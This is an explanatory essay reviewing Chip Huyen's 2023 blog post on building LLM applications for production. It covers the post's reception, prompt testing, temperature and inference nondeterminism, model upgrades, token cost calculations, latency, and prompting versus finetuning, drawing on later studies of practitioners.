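# Chip Huyen's "Building LLM applications for production" (April 2023)

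## What is the post, and how did practitioners receive it?

*Building LLM applications for production* is a long blog post that the machine-learning engineer Chip Huyen published on her website on 11 April 2023. It is about the gap between using a large language model to build an impressive demo and using one to build a program that a company can depend on. ChatGPT had been public for just over four months, and many companies were trying to build their own applications with similar models.

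A large language model (LLM) is trained on a very large amount of text to write text in reply to a prompt, which is the text it receives. For example, the prompt for a shop's customer service chatbot might contain instructions, the shop's returns policy and the customer's latest message. The model reads and writes in tokens, units that are often shorter than a word (Huyen estimates that 250 tokens equal 187 words), and providers such as OpenAI charge by the token. Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference, and Huyen calls each answer a prediction, following her field's older usage. The chatbot is in production once real customers rely on it. LLMOps is the work of keeping it in production by deploying, testing, monitoring and updating it.

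Huyen came to LLM applications from earlier kinds of machine learning. The author's note in her *Designing Machine Learning Systems* (2022) describes her as co-founder and chief executive of Claypot AI, a company developing infrastructure for real-time machine learning, and says she previously worked at NVIDIA, Snorkel AI and Netflix. At NVIDIA she was a core developer of NeMo, a framework for generative AI, and Snorkel AI's page *Chip Huyen* lists her as machine-learning engineer and open source lead. She also taught a Stanford course on designing machine-learning systems, and the book grew out of her lecture notes.

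### The argument and its basis

Huyen wrote the post in response to repeated questions about how LLMs would change the way machine-learning teams work. It opens by claiming that it is easy to make something cool with an LLM but very hard to make something ready for production. It also claims that a lack of engineering rigor in prompt engineering, the craft of writing prompts, makes the models' limitations worse. Huyen attributes this lack of rigor partly to the ambiguity of natural language and partly to the youth of the field. Her diagnosis is fairly hopeful, since a team can improve its own rigor. Her stated aim is to make prompt engineering, "if not deterministic, systematic".

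The rest of the post has three parts. Part 1, the longest, covers the obstacles: ambiguous instructions and answers, cost, latency (the wait between request and answer), the choice between prompting a model and finetuning it on one's own examples, and prompts that stop working when the model changes. In Part 2, Huyen describes how to combine several model calls and outside tools into larger applications, which people around her were starting to call "agents". Part 3 surveys uses she found promising, including programming, teaching and product search.

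The post draws on Huyen's work with several companies building LLM applications, her experience building some herself, and informal conversations, rather than on a systematic study. A manager at the document service Scribd told her how far his estimated costs had fallen. A couple of people with years of LLM experience told her they had accepted the ambiguity and worked around it. A "small survey" of her network produced no agreement on terminology. Her own measurements were also small. She tested latency by running three settings 20 times each, all within two minutes. This is decent evidence of the problems engineers were running into in the spring of 2023, but it doesn't reliably show how common each problem was, because the companies in one consultant's circle are not a random sample.

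Huyen has changed the text very little since publication. An archived early copy has a section headed "The impossibility of cost + latency analysis for LLMs". The current version drops "The impossibility of", though the paragraph below the heading still warns that any such analysis dates quickly. The shorter heading fits better, because the preceding paragraphs contain that kind of analysis. Huyen also added a notice at the top for her then-forthcoming book *AI Engineering* and, in August 2024, a line revising her earlier remark that few applications ran tasks in parallel. The prices and model names are still those of April 2023.

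### Is a demo easy and a product hard?

A first version of an LLM application is easy to build because the provider has already trained the model. Machine-learning teams used to collect data and train their own model before they had anything to show. Now a developer needs only a prompt and a few lines of code to call the model through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another.

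The best evidence that LLM applications are hard to make ready for production comes from a later post on common pitfalls, in which Huyen (2025) retells LinkedIn's experience with a generative AI product. The team reached 80% of the experience it wanted in one month but needed four more months to pass 95%, a slowdown of about twentyfold. The early success had led the team to badly underestimate the remaining work, especially on hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact. A start-up that makes AI sales assistants for online shops told Huyen that going from 80% to 90% took as long as going from nothing to 80%. Extra planning steps made its assistant more accurate but slower, the assistant confused similar tools, and shoppers could combine requests in too many ways for anyone to write a complete set of tests.

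The Decoder's *LinkedIn shares insights into the challenges of putting LLMs to work* and a CIO Dive interview also report the LinkedIn figures, but all three accounts rely on the same team, so they count as one case. LinkedIn also measured the percentages itself, against its own target, which seems to have moved. Bottaro, the LinkedIn employee CIO Dive interviewed, said that the evaluation criteria and guidelines "grew and grew" because they were so hard to codify. Some of the slowdown may therefore have come from the team still working out what a good answer was. This arguably supports Huyen's argument, since a team can give a demo without a written definition of a good answer but would find it difficult to run a product without one.

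Other practitioners shared Huyen's view that an LLM demo is much easier to build than a product. Yan opens *Patterns for Building LLM-based Systems & Products* with AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's remark that it is easy to show a car driving itself around a block, but turning that into a product takes a decade. O'Reilly's *What We Learned from a Year of Building with LLMs (Part III)* also treats getting from a compelling demo to a reliable product as a separate problem. Karpathy's example suggests that the difficulty is not limited to language models. None of these accounts compares an LLM project with a similar project that doesn't use one, so they don't show how much of the difficulty LLMs add.

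Huyen's view of her second claim had shifted by 2025, when she attributed much of the trouble to things other than prompts. Many people had told her that the technical side of their applications was straightforward and the user experience was hard. One team worked on whether meeting summaries should be three or five sentences long, then found that users only wanted the action items meant for them. At Intuit, users were lukewarm about a tax chatbot until the company learned that they hated typing and gave them suggested questions to click on.

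Blaming the AI for a bad product is one of six pitfalls in that post. Another is using generative AI where something simpler would work. A team pitched Huyen an LLM that scheduled household appliances and cut electricity bills by 30% in the team's own experiments. She asked how it compared with running the laundry and charging the car after 10pm, and never heard back. The other pitfalls are starting with too complex a design, reading too much into early success, leaving evaluation entirely to AI judges, and collecting ideas from the whole company without a strategy. Rigor in the 2023 sense appears mainly in the advice on evaluation. In the teams with the best products Huyen had seen, human experts checked between 30 and 1,000 outputs every day.

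The pitfalls post appeared alongside *AI Engineering*, the book that the notice had promised. TWIML AI's podcast episode *AI Engineering Pitfalls with Chip Huyen* (21 January 2025) covers both, including how AI engineering differs from the older machine-learning engineering. According to Huyen's own biography, *AI Engineering* was the most read book on the O'Reilly platform in 2025.

### Reception in 2023

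The software developer Simon Willison linked to Huyen's post on his blog on 14 April 2023, within days of its publication. In a note also titled *Building LLM applications for production*, he called it a "useful, in-depth review" of what it takes to bring an LLM application from prototype to production (Willison, 2023). Huyen's page links to further discussions on Hacker News, LinkedIn and Twitter.

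A day after Willison, Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, was less impressed, at least with the idea of building LLM products. Under the same title as Huyen's post, *Building LLM applications for production*, he asked in a single sentence whether anybody putting an LLM into a product at that point wasn't extremely likely to end up stuck with a massively obsolete system, given how fast things were moving. He did not develop the objection, but he identified a weakness. Huyen herself wrote that when she read a proposal for a book about LLMs, her first thought was that most of it would be outdated in a month. She also quoted an engineer, Vicki Boykis, who ignored most of the news and waited six months to see what stuck.

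The post's closest reply to Bjarnason's worry is its advice to keep a set of test examples and run every prompt against them when the model changes. This helps a team switch to a newer model, but not a team whose whole product has become a standard feature of someone else's. Huyen saw that danger too. She doubted that start-ups selling question-answering over Google Drive or Notion could defend their business, because Google or Notion could probably build the feature in a week. Bjarnason's worry is strongest for such products. It is weaker when a company adds an LLM to a service that customers already want for other reasons, because the company can replace the model.

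Later notices mostly summarized or recommended the post. Weights & Biases' *Claypot.ai Co-founder Outlines Challenges of LLM's in Production*, dated 9 June, covers ambiguity, prompt versioning, cost, latency and finetuning, but omits Parts 2 and 3. Weights & Biases sells tools for tracking machine-learning experiments, and Huyen had written that she would not be surprised to see similar tools for prompts, which probably explains its interest in Part 1. In August an engineer at Looppanel, which produces notes from interview transcripts, recommended the post to anyone who had not read it. *Brief lessons from using LLM APIs in production*, by analyticalmonk, put the main claim more memorably than Huyen had: "Demos will take a weekend, production will keep you up on weekends". Its author had done such work for six months, and a GPT pipeline had just timed out again for no clear reason. This experience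 independently supports Huyen's claim, whereas Willison and Weights & Biases recommended or restated the post without testing anything in it.

One reader translated Huyen's *Building LLM applications for production* (2023) into Korean using the translation program DeepL and corrected the output by hand. The translation still has the old "impossibility" heading, so it probably follows an early copy. It renders "prompt engineering" as "speedy engineering" in one place, and gives Facebook's largest LLaMA model 6.5 billion parameters instead of 65 billion. It also says the fall in costs at Scribd took six months, while both English versions say a year. It is unclear whether Huyen corrected the figure or the translator introduced the discrepancy.

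### The June talk

On 20 June 2023 the MLOps Community, a group for engineers who run machine-learning systems, posted a recording of Huyen's talk *Building LLM Applications for Production* (2023), which has had about 11,000 views. The host, Demetrios Brinkmann, told the audience that whenever he tried to write about something new in the field, she had already done so. Huyen then said she would discuss open challenges, roughly in order of importance, instead of the topic in the title, because everything was changing so fast that she feared advice on building applications would go out of date. She thus came close to conceding Bjarnason's point, at least about advice.

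In Huyen's talk, ten weeks after the post, consistency came first, much as in the post. Hallucination came second and privacy third, and the post has no section on either. The omission of hallucination is more surprising, because Huyen called it one of the biggest obstacles to companies adopting LLMs. She said she had met nobody who knew for sure why models hallucinate, and offered two hypotheses. One is that a model does not understand the causes and effects of its own actions. The other is that finetuning causes hallucination. The people who write the example answers know things the model does not, so training on those answers teaches the model to assert things it doesn't know. On privacy, a company that builds its own chatbot has to keep it from revealing personal information, and a company that buys access to a model depends on the provider's rules. OpenAI at that time kept customers'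 data for 30 days.

The later items on the list were the amount of text a model can use at once, knowledge that goes stale, changes of model, running models on phones or in cars, choosing a model's size, languages other than English, chat as an interface, and the supply of training data. As an example of the language problem, Huyen, who is from Vietnam, asked a model for "generative AI" in Vietnamese and got "reproductive AI". Some languages also need many more tokens than English for the same content, so their speakers can pay more and wait longer.

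### What other practitioners were discussing

In *Themes of Building LLM-based Applications for Production*, Mailach, Simon and colleagues (2024) studied practitioners' videos, which offer a comparison for the post's agenda. They searched YouTube for phrases such as "LLM in Production" and "LLMOps", found 664 videos, and kept the 189 in which practitioners reported on their own work between 2022 and 2024. They transcribed the 92 hours of talk, split the transcripts into 4,100 passages, and used a program to group passages with similar content. Two researchers then discarded the incoherent groups and merged the rest into 20 topics.

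The figures do not measure Huyen's influence. Some of the videos are older than her post, and Mailach and colleagues do not cite it. The sample also partly overlapped with her circle, since many of the videos come from the MLOps Community, which hosted her talk. The program could not assign 1,843 of the passages to a topic, so the shares are probably all too low. The shares are also more consistent with a total of about 178 videos than 189, perhaps because some videos matched no topic.

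| Topic | Share of videos | Place in Huyen's post |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 40.4% | Parts of two sections, on vector databases and on querying company data |
| Evaluation | 28.1% | Short sections on testing prompts and agents |
| Finetuning | 24.2% | A full section |
| Prompt engineering | 23.0% | The frame for all of Part 1 |
| Application security | 18.5% | No section |
| Latency | 12.4% | A section, with her own measurements |
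| Hallucination | 9.6% | No section |
| Agents | 8.4% | Most of Part 2 |
| Costs | 8.4% | A section, with worked prices |

Retrieval means looking up relevant documents and adding them to the prompt, so that the model can answer from material that was not in its training data. Huyen described much the same design in four steps and thought it was the most popular use among companies, but she covered it near the end, under use cases. In the videos it is by far the leading topic, and speakers describe hard engineering choices, such as how to split a long document without separating a passage from the name of the person it is about. Prompt engineering, the focus of the first part of her post, comes up in fewer than a quarter of the videos. Evaluation ranks above prompt engineering, and Mailach and colleagues count the systematic evaluation of prompts and retrieval among practitioners' biggest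 concerns, which is close to what Huyen meant by rigor. Agents were still a minority interest, discussed in 15 videos, and one speaker warned that jumping straight to full autonomy would be a mistake, as it had been with self-driving cars.

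## Why are prompts hard to engineer, and what did the post advise?

Prompts are written in ordinary prose, which is less exact than code. The ambiguity Huyen complained about causes trouble in both the instructions a developer writes and the answers the model gives.

### Silent failures and unpredictable formats

An accidental edit to code will probably stop the program with an error message, but an accidental edit to a prompt won't. If someone deletes the word "not" from a shop chatbot's instruction "do not promise refunds after 30 days", the chatbot keeps running and starts promising refunds. Huyen called this a silent failure, but considered it "just an annoyance" compared with the ambiguity of the model's answers, which she thought could be a dealbreaker. Her ranking seems doubtful, because a badly formatted answer often causes a visible error in the next program, while a missing "not"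 can go unnoticed until customers complain.

One of the two problems with the model's answers is their format. If a program looks for a line reading "Controversy score: 7" and the model writes that it would put the text at about seven out of ten, the program can't read the score, although a person could. In April 2023, developers mostly had to ask for a format in the prompt and check whether they got it.

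Providers have since largely solved this problem. A developer can now supply a schema, a formal description of the fields an answer must contain, and the provider's software enforces it, typically by blocking any token that would break it. OpenAI's *Model guidance* lists this feature, "Structured Outputs", among those of GPT-6. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* recommends the equivalent, except for organizations that manage their own encryption keys, which have to check the output in their own code. But a schema controls only the form of an answer, so a model can still give a text a score it doesn't deserve.

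### What temperature 0 fixes

The other problem is that a model can answer the same request differently each time. Huyen asked readers to imagine an insurance website that shows a new quote on every visit.

The variation comes mainly from the way a model picks tokens. At each step it calculates a score for every token it could write next. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favors tokens with high scores. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

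pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and over 99.99% at 0.1. At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score instead of sampling.

Huyen thought that setting the temperature to 0 was generally good practice and "mostly" solved the consistency problem, but that it didn't make a system trustworthy. She compared such a system to a teacher who grades consistently only when sitting in one particular room. Even at temperature 0, a model can give the same wrong insurance quote a thousand times, or change its quote when the customer writes "8,000 miles a year" instead of "annual mileage: 8,000". A team can find these errors only by comparing the answers with correct ones and trying several wordings.

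Even the repeatability is imperfect. The AI company Thinking Machines explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer continues from different text. Customers can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them.

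To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Both are true, so this difference was harmless. When the company made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, this change increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

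The variation can also affect whether answers are right. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and found that accuracy on mathematics and coding tests varied between them at temperature 0. More precise arithmetic almost removed the variation. It doesn't appear in every run. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt gave the same answer in four batch arrangements, but in a fifth arrangement the answer diverged at the 58th token. The variation is still a problem for teams that rerun a set of tests after each change. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that such tests often rely on an identical prompt at temperature 0 giving an identical answer.

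Developers can no longer follow Huyen's advice on temperature with some newer models. Anthropic tells developers to leave out the temperature setting for Claude Fable 5.2. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user reports that GPT-5 mini accepts only the default temperature of 1, and quotes the error message. To find out how consistent an application is with these models, a team has to run each test several times.

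### Testing a prompt: the controversy scorer

Huyen's example of prompt testing comes from a project in which she looked for a link between how controversial a tweet was and how popular it was. Her prompt asked the model to score a text from 0 to 10 and give a reason. It was a few-shot prompt, meaning that it included a few worked examples:

- "1 + 1 = 2" scored 0.
- An announcement that Twitter would recommend only verified accounts scored 5.
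- A statement that everyone has the right to own and use guns scored 9.
- A call to ban immigration completely scored 10.

She suggested first asking the model to score these four texts. If it can't reproduce the scores in the prompt, the prompt is probably unclear, and the developer should rewrite it or split up the task. She then suggested trying separate texts to see whether the prompt overfits, meaning that the model does well on the example texts but badly on others.

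Her code summarizes each test as a root-mean-square error (RMSE). For each text, it subtracts the expected score from the model's score and squares the result. It then averages the squares and takes the square root:

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

Here e is the error on each text and n is the number of texts. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from canceling out and gives large errors more weight. Huyen published no results, so the model's scores and the four separate texts below are invented.

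| Text | Expected score | Model's score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In the prompt:* 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verified accounts | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Right to own guns | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Ban on immigration | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| *Separate:* The library now closes at six | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Schools should stop giving homework | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Cities should ban private cars | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Voting should be compulsory | 7 | 9 | 4 |

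The RMSE is 0.5 for the texts in the prompt (the squared errors average 0.25) and about 2.1 for the separate texts (the squared errors average 4.5). The model is reusing scores from the examples, which include none between 0 and 5 or between 5 and 9. A developer who ran only the first test would miss this and think the prompt was nearly perfect. Adding examples that score 3 and 7 might help.

Huyen also found it useful to have the model write texts that it would score 4 and then score them. If it gives one of them an 8, it isn't using the scale consistently. This check takes little work because nobody has to write down expected scores. But a model that scored controversy in a strange way would still pass, as long as it did so consistently.

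The expected scores are a matter of opinion, so an RMSE of 0 would mean only that the model agreed perfectly with Huyen about what is controversial. A company would first have to decide what counts as a good answer, as LinkedIn's team did.

### Keeping versions and improving prompts

Small changes to a prompt can change the results a lot, so Huyen advised saving every version with its test results. Git, which most developers already use to track changes to code, is enough. If the word "not" disappears from the refund instruction, the team can see when it happened and restore the old version. The team also needs a test that asks for a late refund, because the saved versions alone won't alert them to the error.

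She then listed techniques for improving a prompt, taken from an OpenAI notebook. One is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking the model to explain its answer step by step. This makes the model write more tokens, so the answer takes longer and costs more.

Another is to generate several answers and take the most common one. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five answers will be right about 84% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 32% of the time. Voting also means paying for five answers, and it conflicts with the advice on temperature, because five answers at temperature 0 will be nearly identical. Huyen also mentioned asking the model to choose the best answer instead, which helps only if the model can recognize a good answer.

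The last technique is to break a big prompt into smaller ones. The controversy scorer could first summarize what a text claims and then score the summary. Each step is easier to test, but the application makes more model calls, and a bad summary leads to a bad score.

Huyen was not very impressed by the wider literature on prompting. She agreed with the AI researcher Lilian Weng that most papers describe tricks that take a few sentences to explain. She also thought that tools for optimizing prompts automatically were expensive and usually just applied the same tricks.

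### When the model changes

Ordinary software should ideally keep working when a component it depends on is updated. Huyen pointed out that nobody can guarantee this for prompts, so she advised rerunning the tests when the model changes.

Huyen was not convinced by the argument, which she had often heard, that rewriting prompts shouldn't be a problem because newer models only get better. A new model may be better overall but worse at some tasks, and a company that uses a model for only one task doesn't benefit from improvements at others. She agreed with people who told her that experimenting with prompts was fast and cheap, but said that companies rarely keep the knowledge behind their prompts in one place. If the person who wrote a prompt leaves, nobody may know why a particular sentence is there. She compared this to inheriting a 700-line database query that nobody dares to touch.

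In *It worked when I prompted it* (2024), AI engineer Soham Chatterjee describes this happening to his small team, which was building a Chrome extension to help non-native speakers write better English. Their carefully written few-shot prompts for OpenAI's davinci-002 model worked very well, but a few weeks into the project, OpenAI withdrew the model and told developers to move to davinci-003. Chatterjee writes that the move "wasn't an easy transition" and that the withdrawal caused the team's longest delays. He doesn't say which prompts failed or how badly, so the case shows that changing models can delay a project, but not why. The team had no choice about switching, so even developers who are happy with an old model need to prepare for a new one.

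The MLOps Community's website dates Chatterjee's article 30 April 2024, but he probably wrote it about a year earlier. He treats davinci-003 as the current replacement, and OpenAI had shut that model down by January 2024. He also mentions a conference "yesterday", which would fit the community's LLM conference in April 2023. If so, he wrote the article at almost the same time as Huyen's post.

Providers now give much the same advice as Huyen. In *A practical guide to building with GPT-5*, OpenAI recommends first running existing prompts unchanged on the developer's own tests. Anthropic describes the move from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 as "mostly drop-in", but notes that instructions such as "answer directly without deliberating" no longer work as before. They usually stopped the older model from reasoning at length before answering, but in Anthropic's tests they didn't stop the newer one at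 medium effort or above. An application that relied on such an instruction and allowed only a short output could run out of tokens before the model wrote any answer.

Old prompts can also limit a better model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns against carrying over every instruction, because the detailed directions that earlier models needed can make the newer model's answers mechanical. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that in a sample of internal coding-agent tests, shorter prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut the number of tokens by 41–66%. OpenAI cautions that results will vary, and suggests removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests. Without tests, a team can't tell which old instructions it still needs.

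Huyen expected tricks such as "I want you to act like…" to stop mattering in the long run. So far this has been only partly true. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, OpenAI again recommends putting a role definition at the top of the prompt.

### What teams do in practice

Huyen doubted that humans would need to tune prompts at all, since models seemed good at writing their own. The best evidence on this comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted between April and November 2025 of agents that already had real users. The researchers interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, 14 in production and six in pilot use. They also collected 306 survey responses and analyzed the 86 that concerned systems in production or pilot use. All the survey questions were optional, so some results are based on far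 fewer answers. The participants came largely from the researchers' own networks and events, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

Of the 53 respondents who said how they wrote their prompts, 34% wrote them by hand and another 45% wrote them by hand with help from an LLM. Only 9% used a program that optimizes prompts automatically, and just one of the 20 interviewed teams had explored such a program. The teams preferred methods they could control and understand. So in 2025 humans were still writing most prompts, though Huyen was right that models would help. The models' share of the work may well have grown since. OpenAI now offers a tool that lets its coding agent, Codex, adapt a project to GPT-5.6 by itself.

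Few of the interviewed teams tested prompts as Huyen had recommended. Fifteen of the 20 had no benchmark set, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. For some teams, building a benchmark took experts months of collecting and labeling data. In the survey, 74% of the 31 people who answered a question on evaluation said humans checked the outputs, and 52% used an LLM as a judge, often together with human checks. A team can release an agent without a test set, but the study left out projects that never reached users, so it can't show whether having a test set makes a release more likely.

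Pan and colleagues also found support for Huyen's warning about newer models. Teams had built their prompts, tests and surrounding code around one model's behavior, so an upgrade could break a working agent. Some teams kept the old model running alongside the new one for this reason, though Pan and colleagues cite only one specific case.

Teams that build coding agents seem to have moved closer to Huyen's advice. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build agents for software engineering, 15 of them at large technology companies, between February and May 2026. They then surveyed 80 others. Many teams now decide early how to evaluate an agent and use the results to guide development. "Without evaluation, you are completely blind," one interviewee said. Teams also review prompts and save versions of them alongside their code.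 These are two of the five changes the researchers described, and between 71% and 95% of survey respondents agreed with each of the five. However, coding agents are unusually easy to evaluate because a developer can check much of their work by running the code.

The interviewees also described a problem that Huyen had not covered. She wrote mainly about teams that decide to use a newer model. Lyu and colleagues found that an agent's behavior can change when the provider updates the model, even if the team changes none of its own code or prompts. They call this "change nothing, change everything". A team that runs its tests only after its own edits would miss such a change.

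Eighteen of the 20 interviewees said they lacked a trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good. One ran the same model and code twice and got different scores, so he couldn't tell a real fault from chance. He also said running the full tests after every change would cost too much. Some teams reduce the cost by testing on a representative sample of tasks or with smaller models, and about three-quarters of the survey respondents rated this kind of approach effective.

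## What did the post say about cost, speed and finetuning?

Huyen used early 2023 prices to calculate the cost of running a test set and of answering customers. She concluded that experimenting with prompts is cheap but running a popular application isn't. Her conclusion holds, although one of her main figures is wrong.

### What a request costs

Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads (the input) and the tokens it writes (the output):

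cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Huyen's main example is a GPT-4 request with 10,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens. At $0.06 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.12 per 1,000 output tokens, the request costs $0.624, of which $0.60 is for input. If a developer tries 25 versions of a prompt on 20 test examples, the 500 requests cost $312.

OpenAI's *Pricing* (2023), archived on 17 March 2023, confirms these prices, but only for a version of GPT-4 that could handle 32,000 tokens at once. The standard version cost half as much, but its limit of 8,192 tokens, given in OpenAI's *GPT-4*, was too low for Huyen's prompt.

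Experiments are cheap because a team needs only a limited number of them. Collecting data and training a model from scratch usually cost far more and took much longer. In production, however, the team pays $0.624 for every request. At that price, the $312 that covers the whole experiment would pay for only 500 customer questions, and a million questions a day would cost $624,000 a day. The long prompt accounts for 96% of the cost in Huyen's example, and much of it may be the same instructions and examples every time.

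### An error in the GPT-3.5 figures

Huyen also wrote that a request to gpt-3.5-turbo, a much cheaper model that OpenAI used in ChatGPT, cost $0.004 with "4k tokens for both input and output". But OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* gives the price as $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, so 4,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens would cost $0.016. If she meant 4,000 tokens in total, the cost would be $0.008.

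Only the smaller request was possible, because the prompt and the answer had to share the model's standard limit, which OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) gives as 4,000 tokens. Huyen's $0.004 would be right for 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, so she may have forgotten to multiply by four. Elsewhere in the post she used the correct price, calculating that cutting 1,000 tokens from each of a million requests would save $2,000.

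The error affects her best-known calculation, which estimates the cost of using gpt-3.5-turbo to make as many predictions as DoorDash. The delivery company's machine-learning models made 10 billion predictions a day in 2021.

| Request | Cost per request | Cost per 1,000 requests | Cost of 10 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huyen's figure | $0.004 | $4 | $40 million |
| 4,000 tokens in total | $0.008 | $8 | $80 million |
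| 4,000 in and 4,000 out | $0.016 | $16 | $160 million |

The correction also reverses one of her comparisons. Amazon's fraud detection service cost about $7.50 per 1,000 predictions, which is more than her $4 figure for gpt-3.5-turbo but less than the corrected $8 or $16.

The corrected figures support Huyen's point more strongly, but the DoorDash example exaggerates the problem. Estimating a delivery time shouldn't take 4,000 tokens. At 100 tokens per prediction, the bill would be $2 million a day. A customer that large probably wouldn't pay the list price. OpenAI suggested that renting dedicated computing capacity could make sense above about 450 million tokens a day, and 10 billion requests of 4,000 tokens would come to 40 trillion.

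### Latency

Huyen's latency test, with 20 runs of each setting, gave these times for gpt-3.5-turbo:

| Input tokens | Output tokens | Median time | 90% of runs finished within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 0.58 s | 0.75 s |
| 232 | 1 | 0.53 s | 0.64 s |
| 228 | 26 | 1.43 s | 1.62 s |

More than quadrupling the input didn't slow the model down. The slight fall in the median is probably chance. Writing 25 more tokens added 0.9 seconds, or about 0.036 seconds per token. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take almost eight seconds.

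A model has the whole prompt from the start, so it can process all the input tokens in parallel. It has to write its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Huyen concluded that the length of the input shouldn't affect latency much.

The inputs in Huyen's test were too short to show that long prompts add little delay. The longest was 232 tokens, while the prompt in her GPT-4 example was 10,000 tokens, about 43 times as long. Even when the chip processes tokens in parallel, it has to do calculations for every token, and the model compares each token with the earlier ones. With a couple of hundred tokens, this may take so little time that network delays hide it, but with 10,000, a user might well notice.

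Huyen's two-minute test also can't show how latency varies over a day. She expected very different times if she repeated the experiment, though she thought the relationship between the three settings would stay similar. She couldn't tell how much of the delay came from the model and how much from the network. She also called APIs like OpenAI's "very unreliable". OpenAI admitted in March 2023 that its uptime had fallen short of its own expectations for two months.

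Running a model on one's own computers was hardly a faster option at the time. The most successful attempt Huyen found with the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA took a few seconds per token.

### Prompting or finetuning?

A finetuned model has already learned the task, so it needs a shorter prompt. Huyen compared prompting and finetuning on data, performance and cost.

Huyen recommended prompting for teams with only a few examples. In her experience, finetuning on hundreds of examples made a noticeable difference, but the result might not be much better than a good prompt. Finetuning can use any number of examples, while the maximum prompt length limits how many fit in a prompt.

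On performance, she cited a study as showing that a prompt is worth about 100 examples and that finetuning does better than prompting as the number of examples grows. But the study, Le Scao and Rush's *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021), compared two ways of finetuning a small language model, not finetuning against prompting alone. One version had an extra output layer that chose a category. The other received a prompt with a blank, such as a passage and a yes-or-no question about it, and learned to fill in the answer. They then calculated how many extra training examples the version without a prompt needed to do equally well.

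The number of examples a prompt was worth depended heavily on the task. On five of the eight tasks, it was between about 280 and 750. On the other three, it was 90, about 3,500 and −424, where the negative number means that the prompt made the task harder to learn. Since Le Scao and Rush finetuned both versions, their results measure how useful a prompt is during finetuning, not when finetuning beats prompting. They also found that the choice of prompt usually made less difference than chance variation between training runs. Huyen's warning that small changes to a prompt matter a lot may therefore apply less to a model trained on that prompt.

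A paper that Huyen cited for a different purpose supports her claim better. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) note that GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, when given only a prompt with a few examples. A finetuned T5 model with one-sixteenth as many parameters scored 89.3. Finetuning had a large advantage in this comparison, but both models were already old by 2023.

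### Would finetuning have saved money?

Huyen calculated the $2,000 saving by assuming that a team could finetune gpt-3.5-turbo, shorten its prompts by 1,000 tokens and keep paying the same price per token. This was impossible in April 2023, when OpenAI offered finetuning only for the older Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci models. A finetuned Davinci cost $0.12 per 1,000 tokens, 60 times the price of gpt-3.5-turbo, and only a finetuned Ada cost less than gpt-3.5-turbo.

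OpenAI opened gpt-3.5-turbo to finetuning on 22 August 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). According to OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, a finetuned version cost $0.012 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.016 per 1,000 output tokens, eight times the ordinary prices. A team therefore had to cut its prompt by more than 87.5% to save money on input. OpenAI reported that early testers had cut theirs by up to 90%.

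For example, suppose finetuning cuts a prompt from 2,000 tokens to 200 and the model writes a 100-token answer. The ordinary model costs $0.0032 per request and the finetuned one $0.0040. Even without counting the cost of training, finetuning saves money here only if the answer is shorter than about 43 tokens.

Finetuning could also save money by letting a smaller model replace a more expensive one, even when shorter prompts alone didn't justify it. OpenAI said that a finetuned gpt-3.5-turbo could match or beat GPT-4 on certain narrow tasks. Standard GPT-4 cost two and a half times as much as the finetuned model for input and almost four times as much for output.

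### Prompt tuning and Alpaca

Huyen also described prompt tuning, which falls between prompting and finetuning. A language model turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. In prompt tuning, the developer puts a few extra embeddings in front of the input and uses training examples to adjust their numbers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The adjusted embeddings don't have to match any words, so a person usually can't read the resulting "prompt".

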